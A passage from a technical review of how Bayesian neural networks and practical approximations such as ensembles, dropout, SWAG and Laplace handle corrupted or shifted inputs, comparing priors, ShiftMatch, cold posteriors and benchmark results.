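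The convolutional network on MNIST was a harder case. EmpCov raised accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise. It did not significantly improve accuracy under brightness or fog, and slightly reduced it on striped digits. Brightness and fog shift a filter's output in proportion to the sum of its weights. Patches differ a great deal in overall brightness, so the EmpCov prior is wide in that direction and does not restrain the sum.

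Izmailov and colleagues wrote a second prior for this problem, which they call SumFilter:

p(w) ∝ N(w | 0, α²I) × Laplace(sum of the filter's weights | 0, γ²)

The second factor in the SumFilter prior favours filters whose weights add up to nearly zero, so their output barely changes when brightness changes uniformly. Without this factor, the sum of the 25 weights in a 5-by-5 filter, each with variance 0.01, has a prior standard deviation of 0.5. With SumFilter, the Bayesian network did at least as well as the MAP solution on every MNIST corruption except impulse noise and an edge-detection filter. But SumFilter did not improve accuracy under Gaussian noise, where EmpCov had helped most. In a fully connected network, it helped only with fog and brightness.

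The assumption behind the SumFilter prior is also reasonable, since a brighter 7 is still a 7. But the prior was proposed only after the network had been seen to fail on brightness and fog. If each new kind of corruption needs its own prior, the priors are being fitted to the benchmark, and users get little protection from kinds of corruption it doesn't include.

A more general family of priors carries the same risk. It keeps the principal components but replaces their variances with powers λ, λ², λ³ and so on, where a smaller λ shrinks the low-variance directions faster. Izmailov and colleagues introduce it because variance can be a poor guide to relevance. If people wrote digits on many kinds of wallpaper, the wallpaper might account for most of the variance, and EmpCov would favour weights that respond to it. On corrupted digits, fast decay helped with Gaussian noise and zigzag lines,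 while slow decay was better for fog and translation. Choosing λ therefore requires knowing which corruption to expect. Izmailov and colleagues also tuned all their priors by grid search and reported the best results, so their figures show what each prior can achieve with good tuning.

### Where variance misleads

EmpCov fails in the opposite kind of shift, where a feature that predicted the label in training stops being informative. Izmailov and colleagues measured this on Shift-MNIST, the earlier test in which ten pixels reveal the digit only during training:

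| Method | Accuracy, fully connected | Log loss, fully connected | Accuracy, convolutional | Log loss, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP solution | 88.7% | 0.53 | 48.6% | 2.21 |
| Deep ensemble | 88.7% | 0.53 | 73.0% | 1.04 |
| Bayesian, standard prior | 90.8% | 0.60 | 64.3% | 1.33 |
| Bayesian, EmpCov | 87.0% | 1.15 | 64.4% | 1.45 |

EmpCov did not improve accuracy in the convolutional network and lowered it by four points in the fully connected one, where log loss nearly doubled. The ten pixels vary strongly across the training images, so they contribute heavily to the largest principal components, and EmpCov makes large network weights on them more probable.

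Zellner's g-prior has a covariance proportional to Σ⁻¹, so it widens the prior in the directions where EmpCov narrows it. The following table is calculated for Bayesian linear regression with 60,000 training examples and a label noise variance of 1. All three priors give a weight variance of 1 where the inputs have variance 1. The table covers a direction in which the training inputs have a spread of only 0.001, and it omits ε.

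| Prior | Prior variance of the weight | Posterior variance | Variance added to the output by input noise of spread 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian | 1 | 0.94 | 0.009 |
| EmpCov | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.00000001 |
| Zellner's g-prior | 1,000,000 | 17 | 0.17 |

The data constrain most of the extra freedom that Zellner's prior allows, but the output is still much more sensitive to noise than under the independent Gaussian prior. If the data don't vary at all in some direction, their covariance matrix Σ has no inverse and the prior would have infinite variance in that direction.

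Zellner's prior makes sense when the scale of an input depends on an arbitrary choice of units. People's heights vary by about 0.0001 when recorded in kilometres, so EmpCov would almost remove height from a medical model. Zellner's prior gives the same predictions in kilometres and centimetres. Pixels share one scale, so low variance is better evidence of irrelevance in photographs, though Shift-MNIST shows that high variance is not good evidence of relevance.

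### Matching corrupted images to the training data

EmpCov changes the prior, so using it means sampling a new posterior, which is very expensive for a large network. Wang and Aitchison avoid this by changing the likelihood instead. They first show that multiplying the inputs by the square root of their training covariance, with a standard prior on the weights, gives the same distribution over the first layer's outputs as EmpCov. They then look for a transformation that has no effect on the training data. The result, ShiftMatch, is

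ShiftMatch(H) = (H − M_test) C_test^(−1/2) C_train^(1/2) + M_train

Here H contains the inputs or hidden features of a batch of test images, M is the mean and C is the covariance. The first two steps centre the test features and remove their correlations, and the last two give them the mean and correlations of the training set. When H comes from the training set, the steps cancel and the features do not change, so the likelihood of the training labels, and therefore the posterior, stays the same. Wang and Aitchison could thus reuse the samples from the 2021 HMC study instead of drawing new ones.

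If the training images have a spread of 0.01 in some direction, noise with a spread of 0.1 makes the test images about ten times as variable in that direction. ShiftMatch shrinks them by the same factor, so the random weights in that direction act on values no larger than those in training. If the training spread is 1, the same noise hardly changes the total spread, so ShiftMatch hardly changes the images in that direction.

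ShiftMatch can also undo blur, which the dead-input theory does not explain well. If blur halves the strength of some fine pattern in every photograph, the test images vary half as much in that pattern, and ShiftMatch doubles the pattern's strength to restore it. Wang and Aitchison prove that this correction is exact for any uniform, linear blur, given unlimited images. The proof relies on inverting the blur, so it does not cover patterns that the blur has erased. ShiftMatch can reduce the size of random grain, but cannot separate it from the picture.

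Because the full covariance matrix of a convolutional layer would be enormous, Wang and Aitchison treat each channel separately and approximate its spatial covariance with one matrix for height and one for width. They apply the correction at every layer because correcting only the input was much less effective. This suggests that EmpCov is limited by acting only on the first layer.

They tested the HMC samples, a deep ensemble of 50 networks and single networks on CIFAR-10-C. For comparison, they tried a simpler correction that matches only the mean and variance of each channel, much like batch normalisation computed on the test images. The table gives the accuracy gain, in percentage points, over the same method without correction.

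| Method and correction | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, means and variances | 4.5 | 10.9 | 21.9 |
| HMC, ShiftMatch | 5.2 | 12.8 | 24.6 |
| Deep ensemble, means and variances | 1.4 | 4.9 | 10.6 |
| Deep ensemble, ShiftMatch | 1.8 | 6.2 | 12.4 |
| Single network, means and variances | 1.3 | 4.2 | 8.2 |
| Single network, ShiftMatch | 2.8 | 7.7 | 13.1 |

At severity 5, ShiftMatch improved the Bayesian network by 24.6 points and the ensemble by 12.4. Corruption evidently disturbs hidden features more in the sampled networks than in ordinary ones, as one would expect if random weights amplify it. Even if the HMC chains missed some regions, as has been suspected, the regions they found contained networks that could classify corrupted images, because the same samples did well once their feature statistics were back to normal.

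Almost nine-tenths of the HMC gain at severity 5 came from the simpler correction, which restores the usual spread of each unit's input. This fits the earlier example in which noise pushed units that respond to cat-like features above zero, and the model confidently classified a frog as a cat. Restoring the usual spread would keep most of those units switched off. This result is weaker evidence about dead directions, because the correction does not target them specifically and the gains are averages over many kinds of damage.

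Comparing a Bayesian network that uses ShiftMatch with a plain deep ensemble is unfair, because ShiftMatch uses a batch of images with the same corruption, while the plain ensemble classifies each image alone. Wang and Aitchison call the need for such a batch the method's key limitation. When both used ShiftMatch, the Bayesian network and the ensemble performed very similarly. ShiftMatch removed the Bayesian network's disadvantage under corruption but gave it no clear lead over the ensemble, even though the Bayesian network took far more computation to train.

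ShiftMatch needs a batch of images, which matters less when a camera adds the same grain to thousands of pictures. When Wang and Aitchison mixed clean and corrupted images half and half, ShiftMatch still raised accuracy, but by less. It worked nearly as well when 2,000 newly collected photographs of the same kind replaced the original training set. However, it cannot help with a single grainy picture, and it could do harm if a batch differs from the training data for a reason other than corruption. For example, if every picture in the batch showed a ship at sea, matching their average colours to those of a mixed training set would distort undamaged pictures.

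Its effect on uncertainty was mixed. The AUROC for flagging house numbers rose from 0.874 to 0.920 but barely changed for CIFAR-100. Deep ensembles had the lowest calibration error under corruption, although Wang and Aitchison caution that calibration errors are hard to compare between methods with such different accuracies.

Slavutsky and Blei's prior also depends on unlabelled test inputs, but it uses them to lower confidence, while ShiftMatch uses them to make unusual images look ordinary. ShiftMatch does assume in advance that a change affecting a whole batch is a nuisance, but it learns what the nuisance is from the test images. Its results therefore measure adaptation to a corruption rather than robustness to an unforeseen one.

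### Noise inside the network

Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2022), in *Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks*, keep a single setting of the weights and infer a posterior over random numbers that multiply the signals entering or leaving each hidden unit. A network has far fewer units than weights, so this takes much less computation than inferring a posterior over the weights. It also avoids the problem with dead inputs, because the weights are still a MAP solution.

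The random multipliers have a further benefit. During training, the network has to give the right label although its hidden signals keep changing, and some of these changes resemble the effect of a damaged input. Trinh and colleagues call them implicit corruptions. To make them more varied, they add a term to the usual variational objective:

new objective = usual objective + γ × entropy of the multipliers' distribution

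A larger γ spreads the multipliers more widely. In a first test without this term, they trained two networks on CIFAR-10 whose multipliers started with standard deviations of about 0.16 and 0.32. The network with the wider multipliers had the better log-likelihood on clean images and at every corruption severity. For one CIFAR-10 photograph, they compared the network's outputs on 95 corrupted versions with its outputs on the clean version under random multipliers. With the wider multipliers, the clean-image outputs covered many more of the outputs for severe corruptions.

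Raising γ helps only up to a point. On CIFAR-100, the best value was higher for more severe corruption, but values that suited severe corruption made predictions on clean images worse, so the right choice depends on how much corruption is expected. In the final comparison, node-based networks had the lowest error and the best log-likelihood on corrupted images from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights visited late in training, did best on CIFAR-10. Node-based networks were worse calibrated than the other methods on clean CIFAR-100 images, but their calibration worsened much less as corruption increased.

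The belief that small internal disturbances should not change the label is general enough to hold in advance, and the method needs no list of corruptions. However, the method does not average over weights, so it does not test the prior over them. Multipliers also cannot imitate every kind of image noise, because a black pixel has the value zero (before any rescaling) and stays zero when multiplied by any number.

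### Cooling the posterior

A cold posterior raises the whole posterior to a power:

p_T(w|D) ∝ (p(D|w) p(w))^(1/T), with T below 1

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that lowering the temperature T improved accuracy and log loss for a ResNet-20 on clean CIFAR-10 images once T was below about 0.1. The best temperature was well below 1 for every Gaussian prior variance they tried, from 0.001 to 10. When they generated data from the prior itself, so that the model was correct by construction, T = 1 was best, which suggests that the prior or the likelihood is wrong for real data.

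Cooling should help with dead inputs, because it multiplies the variance of a Gaussian prior by T. At T = 0.01, the weights of the 300 dead inputs in the linear example have a variance of 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the same reduction as with EmpCov. As T approaches zero, the posterior concentrates at the MAP solution.

Izmailov and colleagues found roughly the pattern this predicts. On digits, temperatures of 0.01 and 0.001 considerably improved accuracy under Gaussian noise but made little difference under most other corruptions. At 0.01, accuracy fell on brightened and striped digits. On CIFAR-10, cooling improved accuracy on noisy images but only marginally across all corruptions, and it clearly lowered accuracy on clean images. Wenzel and colleagues had seen clean accuracy rise with cooling. Data augmentation may explain part of the difference, since Izmailov and colleagues used none.

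The selective benefit is good evidence that excess variance in the weights causes the trouble with noise. But cooling is a crude repair, because it narrows the posterior everywhere, including where the uncertainty is useful, whereas EmpCov narrows it only where the inputs hardly vary. A low temperature also does not correspond to a belief that many people hold. Wenzel and colleagues note that T = 0.01 is equivalent to having seen 100 copies of the data set, with a correspondingly narrower prior. Aitchison's account of curated labels could justify some sharpening, but justifying T = 0.01 would take about 100 unanimous labellers per image.

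Trinh and colleagues describe their extra entropy term as a *hot* posterior, with a temperature above 1. That temperature applies to the multipliers, while each weight has a single fixed value, as it would at a temperature of zero, so their result need not contradict the findings above. Both methods reduce the random variation in unused weights.

### Stating the invariance through the data

The most direct way to teach a network that grain is irrelevant is to train it on grainy photographs with their correct labels. Data augmentation does this with altered copies of the training images. Adding grain with a spread of 0.1 also makes the inputs vary by at least that much in every direction. In the earlier regression calculation, an input spread of 0.1 was enough to reduce a weight's variance to 14% of its prior value.

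For a Bayesian, the difficulty is how to count the copies. Suppose a network gives "frog" a probability of 0.9 on a clean photograph and 0.5 on its grainy copy, with the rest on "cat". There are at least three ways to score the single label:

| Way of combining the copies | Frog | Cat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the probabilities | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Average the logarithms | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
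| Average the probabilities | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Multiplying treats one label as two independent observations and makes the posterior too sharp. Averaging the logarithms, as training on randomly chosen copies effectively does, counts the label once, but the results for the two classes do not add up to 1. Only the last row gives a probability distribution over the label. Using it means averaging the network's outputs over altered copies at test time too, because that average is the model's prediction.

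Wenzel and colleagues suspected that such departures from a proper likelihood, along with dropout and batch normalisation, might explain why cold posteriors help. The benefit persisted in a ResNet without any of these, though they call the experiment slightly inconclusive. They also cite work in which a temperature of 1/5 arose from counting augmented data five times.

Of all the repairs, augmenting the training images with grain expresses the relevant belief most directly. Its weakness is that it covers only some corruptions. Trinh and colleagues object that the corruptions must be listed in advance, and Geirhos and colleagues found that training on one kind of noise can help little with another. CIFAR-10-C was released with a request not to train on its corruptions, so augmenting with grain would spoil it as a test of robustness to noise. That is no reason to avoid the repair in practice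 when the camera is known to produce grainy images.

### Priors taken from pretrained models

When a modeller cannot specify everything that is irrelevant in a photograph, they can try to learn it from other photographs. In *Pre-Train Your Loss*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) use SWAG to fit a Gaussian to the weights of a pretrained network, multiply its covariance by a factor λ of at least 1, and use the result as the prior for the feature-extracting layers on a new task. The factor allows for differences between the two tasks and is chosen on held-out data from the new one. They argue that such a prior is legitimate as long as it does not come from the same labelled data as the likelihood, because any informative prior reflects earlier data.

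Whether a transfer prior would help with grain depends on its covariance. *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective* (2025) shows that several transfer methods are Gaussian priors that differ only in their mean and covariance. The simplest informative prior is an independent Gaussian centred on the pretrained weights. That alone does not fix the problem with dead inputs, because if a pixel is black throughout the new training set, the posterior for its weight is the same as the prior. The weight now varies around its pretrained value instead of zero, but by just as much if the prior has the same width.

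A covariance from SWAG should do better. Izmailov and colleagues argue that weight decay shrinks unused combinations of weights during training, so SWAG is likely to give combinations unused in pretraining very little variance. A prior built this way would be narrow in those directions, though λ widens it again. An exact posterior from pretraining might be a worse prior, since it would keep the full original variance in those directions. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that the learned covariance consistently beat an independent Gaussian with the same learned mean on CIFAR-100. They measured that advantage in ordinary test accuracy, so it supports using informative covariances but doesn't show how they perform under noise.

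Recent work has mostly used the simpler prior. *On-the-Fly Fine-Tuning of Foundational Neural Network Potentials* (2025), which models the forces between atoms, centres an independent Gaussian on pretrained weights. It reports only two earlier attempts to transfer knowledge through a Bayesian network's prior, and describes Shwartz-Ziv's version as impractical for existing pretrained models because the prior must be constructed during pretraining. *Active and transfer learning with partially Bayesian neural networks* (2025) takes prior means from networks trained on simulations and applies them to laboratory data. In a toy regression, *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization* (2025) found that a pretrained prior mean reduced error most when the new task had 20 training points or fewer. These are gains in data efficiency rather than in robustness to damaged inputs.

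*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) tests distribution shift in language models. The method fine-tunes a pretrained model through a small set of extra weights and treats the adaptation as Bayesian. After training on one set of science questions, it had the best accuracy on five of six shifted test sets. A Laplace approximation added after training was better calibrated on the original questions and on two similar sets, while *Bayesian-LoRA* was better calibrated on three of four distant subjects, including law and health. This reversal is a reason not to choose a repair for mild noise by its results on severe shifts.

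*Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (Rochussen and Fortuin, 2026) learns the prior from a collection of related datasets. One set of parameters describes the prior over weights, and separate networks turn each dataset into an approximate posterior. Training rewards both accurate predictions on held-out points and a good approximation to the posterior. Because the prior and the networks have separate parameters, a user can fix the prior for some layers to keep it from overfitting when only a few datasets are available.

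This lets researchers test how much the choice of approximation matters with a good prior. Whether the learned prior helps with the grainy frog would depend on the datasets in the collection. It can favour networks that ignore grain if many of those datasets include grainy pictures with correct labels, but datasets of only clean photographs would provide no more evidence about grain than CIFAR-10 does.

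## How practical approximations behave on mildly shifted inputs

People who need uncertainty from a working classifier usually train several networks and average their predictions, leave dropout on at prediction time, or fit a Gaussian around one trained network. Few run HMC or learn a prior from other datasets. The three common methods are crude approximations to the posterior, but they often do better than HMC on noisy images.

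### The 2019 comparison

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues introduced the approach that later tests of such methods followed. They trained ordinary networks, dropout networks, variational networks and deep ensembles on images, text and advertising data, then tested them on data increasingly different from the training data. For photographs, they used the CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C corruptions at every severity.

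They also tried temperature scaling, which divides a trained network's outputs, before they become probabilities, by a single number chosen on held-out clean data. A number above 1 lowers the network's confidence without changing any predicted class. (This temperature is unrelated to that of a cold posterior.)

Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the shift grew. Good calibration on clean data was a poor predictor of calibration under shift. Temperature scaling, for example, did well on clean data but worse than other methods once the shift was large. Deep ensembles did best on most measures, and about five members were enough to get most of the benefit.

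Two years later, the HMC study found that a much closer approximation to the posterior was less robust than an ensemble. After that, it was hard to argue that ensembles had done well because they approximated the posterior better than their rivals.

### Why cruder methods escape

Izmailov and colleagues attribute the difference to the dead directions, where posterior samples take random values and the MAP solution stays near zero. A method avoids this problem if it stays close to the MAP solution in those directions, however it behaves elsewhere.

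Deep ensembles stay close to MAP because every member is a MAP solution. Weight decay leaves SWAG with very little spread in the dead directions. In Monte Carlo dropout, the full network is roughly a MAP solution, and if it ignores a dead direction, so do the smaller networks left after dropout removes some of its units.

Variational inference needs a closer look, because it does try to match the posterior. Take again two pixels that are always equal in training, so that the data determine only the sum of their weights. Suppose that the posterior variance is 0.0001 along the sum and 0.01, the same as in the prior, along the difference. The usual variational Gaussian treats the two weights as independent, so it cannot be narrow along one diagonal and wide along the other. The best fit gives each weight a variance of

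2 / (1/0.0001 + 1/0.01) ≈ 0.0002

The difference therefore gets a fiftieth of its true variance, and noise that makes the two pixels unequal does much less harm. A variational Gaussian with unrestricted covariance would be a better approximation because it would match the posterior along the difference, but it would make worse predictions here. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that it would have the same weakness as exact inference.

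The exception is a pixel that is always black. Its weight is a dead direction by itself, so the independent Gaussian can give it the full prior variance. On handwritten digits, which have both black borders and other linear relations, variational inference should then fall somewhere between the MAP solution and HMC under noise. Izmailov and colleagues tested this with a fully connected network. (Their table labels the clean column "CIFAR-10", but the digits are from MNIST.)

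| Test digits | MAP | Variational | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Rescaled | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripes | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
| Edge detection | 68.0% | 70.0% | 63.3% |

The argument about dead directions explains why variational inference copes with Gaussian noise better than HMC does, but it fits the rest of the table less well. Under motion blur and rescaling, variational inference is no better than HMC. Under brightness it beats even the MAP solution, by 18 points, and a smaller spread in dead directions can't explain that, because the MAP solution has no spread. Raising the brightness also brightens the black border. The independent Gaussian could match the prior on the weights attached to those pixels, so it should do badly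 there. Perhaps training stopped before the variances of those weights had grown to their best values.

A Laplace approximation over all the weights should have the same problem, because it keeps the prior's full variance in every dead direction. Most versions in use avoid this by treating only the last layer as uncertain, which leaves the first-layer weights at their MAP values.

### Recent results on corrupted photographs

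David applies a different kind of Laplace approximation, Tubular Low-Rank Laplace (TRL), to all the weights. Starting from one trained network, TRL finds the 30 directions in weight space in which the training loss curves most sharply. It then samples around points along a path leading away from that network, with a spread chosen on held-out clean images. On CIFAR-100, sampling only around the trained network gave most of the benefit.

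Sharp curvature means that the data determine a direction well, so TRL puts nearly all its spread where the posterior is narrow and almost none in the dead directions. It should therefore be about as robust to noise as the network it starts from. David tested it on CIFAR-100-C, averaging over 19 corruptions and all five severities:

| Method | Accuracy | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 47.1% | 2.78 | 0.234 |
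| Single network with temperature scaling | 47.1% | 2.39 | 0.118 |
| SWAG with independent weights | 47.3% | 2.77 | 0.234 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 47.5% | 2.55 | 0.172 |
| TRL | 47.3% | 2.46 | 0.118 |
| Deep ensemble | 50.9% | 2.29 | 0.114 |

Only the ensemble made noticeably fewer mistakes; none of the methods that start from one network gained half a percentage point of accuracy. TRL and temperature scaling both halved the calibration error. Temperature scaling had the lower log loss of the two, although it has only one adjustable parameter and no posterior.

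On clean CIFAR-100 images, a linearised Laplace approximation of the last layer was 73.9% accurate and had a calibration error of 0.368. At that accuracy, overconfidence could account for at most 0.261 of the error, so the network must have been underconfident on many of the images. It was also the best method at telling house numbers from CIFAR-100 images, with an AUROC of 0.903 against 0.862 for the ensemble. Choosing a method by its detection score would therefore have meant choosing the one that was worst calibrated on clean images.

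Because ensembles are expensive, researchers have looked for cheaper imitations. BatchEnsemble gives all its members one shared weight matrix W and multiplies it, entry by entry, by a simple pattern for each member:

W_i = W ∘ (r_i s_iᵀ)

The vectors r_i and s_i rescale the rows and columns. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, four separate networks need about 1.05 million weights, while four BatchEnsemble members need about 266,000, 1.6% more than a single network. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) compares BatchEnsemble with a true ensemble on clean CIFAR-10 images and on images corrupted at severity 5. The last column gives the disagreement between members, measured by the epistemic part of the entropy.

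| Method | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Corrupted ECE | Corrupted log loss | Corrupted disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 55.8% | 0.323 | 2.55 | – |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 54.7% | 0.308 | 2.36 | 0.008 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 57.8% | 0.251 | 2.05 | 0.088 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 57.5% | 0.206 | 1.68 | 0.176 |

BatchEnsemble behaved almost like a single network, and its members made nearly identical predictions. In a follow-up on digits, the members' weights pointed in nearly the same direction. Zamyatin and colleagues note that BatchEnsemble's inventors reported better results with larger networks and longer training, so the failure may depend partly on scale.

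The true ensemble was only 1.7 points more accurate than the single network on corrupted images. Its advantage was mostly in calibration, but it was still poorly calibrated. It was right 57.5% of the time, and if all its calibration error came from overconfidence, its average confidence was 78%. However, these images were the most heavily corrupted, and people may also fail to recognise many of them. Kim and colleagues found that ensembles lose much less accuracy under mild corruption.

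### Shifts that nobody designed

Data from a new hospital or laboratory usually differ from the training data in several ways at once, unlike artificial corruptions, which change one thing at a time. Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, studied such changes in rodent sleep scoring, where each four-second window of a recording is labelled as wakefulness, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. They trained two kinds of network, U-Sleep and CNN-GRU, on 169 day-long recordings of ordinary mice, then tested them on narcoleptic mice, on mice from other laboratories and on rats.

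These shifts resemble the grainy frog in that human experts can still score the recordings. But laboratories also label differently, so the shifts are not pure covariate shift. The table gives averages over the five shifted groups. F1 measures accuracy, counting the three sleep stages equally.

| Method | U-Sleep F1 | U-Sleep log loss | CNN-GRU F1 | CNN-GRU log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 76.0 | 0.481 | 77.1 | 0.423 |
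| MAP with temperature scaling | 76.0 | 0.460 | 77.1 | 0.396 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 76.0 | 0.481 | 77.1 | 0.423 |
| Variational, independent weights | 79.6 | 0.415 | 77.4 | 0.390 |
| Stochastic-gradient Langevin | 80.6 | 0.362 | 78.7 | 0.375 |
| SWAG | 79.2 | 0.376 | 78.8 | 0.361 |
| Deep ensemble | 82.1 | 0.299 | 79.7 | 0.347 |
| MultiSWAG | 82.5 | 0.311 | 78.9 | 0.352 |

The best method improved F1 by only 2.2 points for U-Sleep and 1.4 for CNN-GRU on recordings like those in training, but by up to 6.5 and 2.6 points under shift. Methods that combine separately trained networks did best overall, as in 2019. The exact ranking of the methods is less certain, because the shifted groups have only 4 to 28 recordings each and the U-Sleep MAP score varied by several points between training runs.

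Temperature scaling helped much less on sleep recordings than on CIFAR-100-C. It closed about 80% of the gap in log loss between a single network and an ensemble on CIFAR-100-C, but only 12% for U-Sleep and 36% for CNN-GRU on sleep recordings. This is probably because temperature scaling can correct only the overconfidence visible on unshifted data. The CIFAR-100 network was badly overconfident on clean images, so the correction was large and carried over to corrupted ones. The sleep networks needed hardly any correction on familiar recordings, so scaling barely changed their confidence on unfamiliar ones.

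The averaged predictions were clearly more useful for some practical purposes, such as deciding which windows to hand over to an expert. If the expert takes the windows a network is least sure about, the error rate on the rest is 5.4% with the U-Sleep MAP network and 2.6% with MultiSWAG, averaged over all possible shares of windows handed over.

Averaging over networks did not help to find the windows on which two human scorers disagreed. All the methods had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77 on that task, and splitting the uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts made no consistent difference. Averaging mainly adds uncertainty about which network is right, and in this study that was a poor guide to human disagreement, which matters if a classifier should be uncertain where people would disagree.

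### Large pretrained models

Many classifiers now start from a network pretrained on a very large dataset. In *Flat Posterior Does Matter For Bayesian Model Averaging*, Lim, Yeom and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned such networks with a method that favours flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly. At each step, the method finds the nearby posterior with the highest loss and adjusts the current posterior to reduce that loss. After fine-tuning on ten CIFAR images per class, it was more accurate than every method it was compared with at all severities of CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, including the mildest.

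Favouring flat solutions is unlikely to fix the problem of dead directions, however. Lim and colleagues measure flatness by the curvature of the training loss, which is zero in a dead direction, so large random weights in that direction would not make a solution less flat by this measure. Their networks avoid the problem because only the last layer and the normalisation layers have a posterior.

They also fine-tuned the last layer of CLIP, a model pretrained on images paired with text, on 16 ImageNet photographs per class. They tested it on ImageNet, on ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs of the same classes), on sketches and on two other variants:

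| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Sketches | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 68.3% | 61.9% | 48.2% | 61.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 70.0% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 62.0% |
| SWAG | 70.1% | 63.4% | 49.0% | 62.3% |
| Flat-posterior method | 72.4% | 64.9% | 49.3% | 63.0% |

On ImageNet-V2, the mildest of the shifts, SWAG raised accuracy by less than half a point and the flat-posterior method by about two points. Replacing the vision transformer inside CLIP with a ResNet-50 lowered accuracy by 15 points on average, so the choice of pretrained model affected accuracy far more than the choice of posterior did.

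A posterior may be unnecessary for good calibration on familiar photographs. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, TRL improved the calibration of a ResNet-50 in all ten of David's test splits, but temperature scaling improved it more and also gave a lower log loss. Calibration could still be a reason to use a posterior under shift, since the sleep results show that temperature scaling can fail when the network looks well calibrated beforehand.

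There is less evidence for language models. In the *Bayesian-LoRA* tests, the better-calibrated method changed with the size of the shift. These results suggest that a Laplace approximation, which takes little compute, may be enough when the shift is small, but they come from one set of experiments.

Semantic entropy needs no posterior over weights. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) include it in *probly*, a software library for uncertainty methods. The method samples several answers to the same question, groups those with the same meaning and measures how evenly the answers are spread over the groups. If eight answers out of ten agree and the other two share a different meaning, the entropy is 0.50. If all ten agree, it is zero. All the answers come from one set of weights, so the score cannot show whether another model that fits the training data equally well would answer differently.

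### Rankings that change with the task and the data

Hofman and colleagues also used their library to compare many uncertainty methods on three tasks. In one, a ResNet-50 could decline to classify the ImageNet photographs it was least sure about, and the ordinary single network was hard to beat. In another, the task was to detect textures and unfamiliar species, and deep ensembles and several other methods clearly beat the single network. Evidential networks, which learn to output their own uncertainty directly, were among the worst at both. Neither task involves damaged pictures of known objects, and because the ranking changed between them, the best method on either may not be the best at handling the grainy frog.

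Similarly, in the sleep study, two older sleep-scoring programs, Spindle and Somnotate, were better than all the Bayesian methods at detecting recordings from a shifted group but had the worst log loss on those recordings.

Rankings can also depend on which training examples a researcher happens to have. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, trained six methods on 50 random samples of each size from 30 to 500 examples. Their tasks were regression problems without any shift, and their main score compares the whole predicted distribution with the observed value. They then estimated the probability that Monte Carlo dropout is truly better than a deep ensemble:

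- On synthetic data, it was 1.4% with 30 training examples and practically 100% with 50.
- On data about the energy efficiency of buildings, it was practically 100% with 50 examples and 1.9% with 200.
- On data about the strength of concrete, it was 45% with 200 examples, and even 500 were too few to settle the matter.

A true difference can also be too small to show up reliably in one experiment. With 50 synthetic examples, dropout had an average score of 0.192 and the ensemble 0.206, where lower is better. The scores varied between samples with standard deviations of 0.015 and 0.017. If the two scores vary independently, dropout would do better in only about 73% of experiments.

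Image benchmarks use tens of thousands of training examples, so their rankings should be steadier. However, each method is usually trained three to five times on the same examples from different random starts, which does not show how much the rankings would change with different training data. Ensembles have outperformed single networks in so many studies that this result would probably hold, but small differences, such as those between TRL and dropout, might not.

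### Perturbations chosen by an adversary

A Bayesian network could resist gradient-based attacks and still be fragile under random noise. These attacks change each pixel in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Izmailov and colleagues cite a proof by Ginevra Carbone and others that Bayesian networks resist them in the limit of unlimited data and very large networks. Averaging over posterior samples can block such attacks, as it does with dead pixels. The samples' weights on a dead pixel are random with mean zero, so the effects of brightening it slightly cancel across samples, and the averaged prediction has no gradient for the attacker to follow. Random noise does not depend on the gradient, and when it is strong enough its effects no longer cancel. The proof does not cover attacks that search without gradients, and real networks are far from its idealised limit.

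### What the success of ensembles is evidence for

Wilson and Izmailov (2021), in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, argue against calling ensembles a non-Bayesian rival to Bayesian methods. Every practical method for neural networks only approximates the Bayesian model average, so in their view methods should be judged by how closely they approximate it. They argue that someone who can use only 10 to 100 networks should avoid near-duplicates. Two samples from the same region of weight space usually give almost the same predictions, while a network trained from a new starting point gives different ones. The networks need not be posterior samples, because the aim is to estimate an integral and random sampling is only one way to do that.

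They support this with a small regression problem, using ten HMC chains of 500 samples each as the reference. Adding members to an ensemble brought its predictions much closer to the reference, while drawing more samples from a variational Gaussian hardly helped. On CIFAR-10-C, the ensemble's predictions also matched HMC's much better than variational predictions did. If ensembles are the closest practical approximation, their success is evidence in favour of Bayesian inference.

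Tom Minka objected to a looser use of the word "Bayesian" because a Bayesian average settles on one hypothesis as data accumulate, whereas some ensemble methods gain by combining hypotheses permanently. Wilson and Izmailov reply that deep ensembles behave like the Bayesian average in this respect, because their members also converge on one function when the data determine it.

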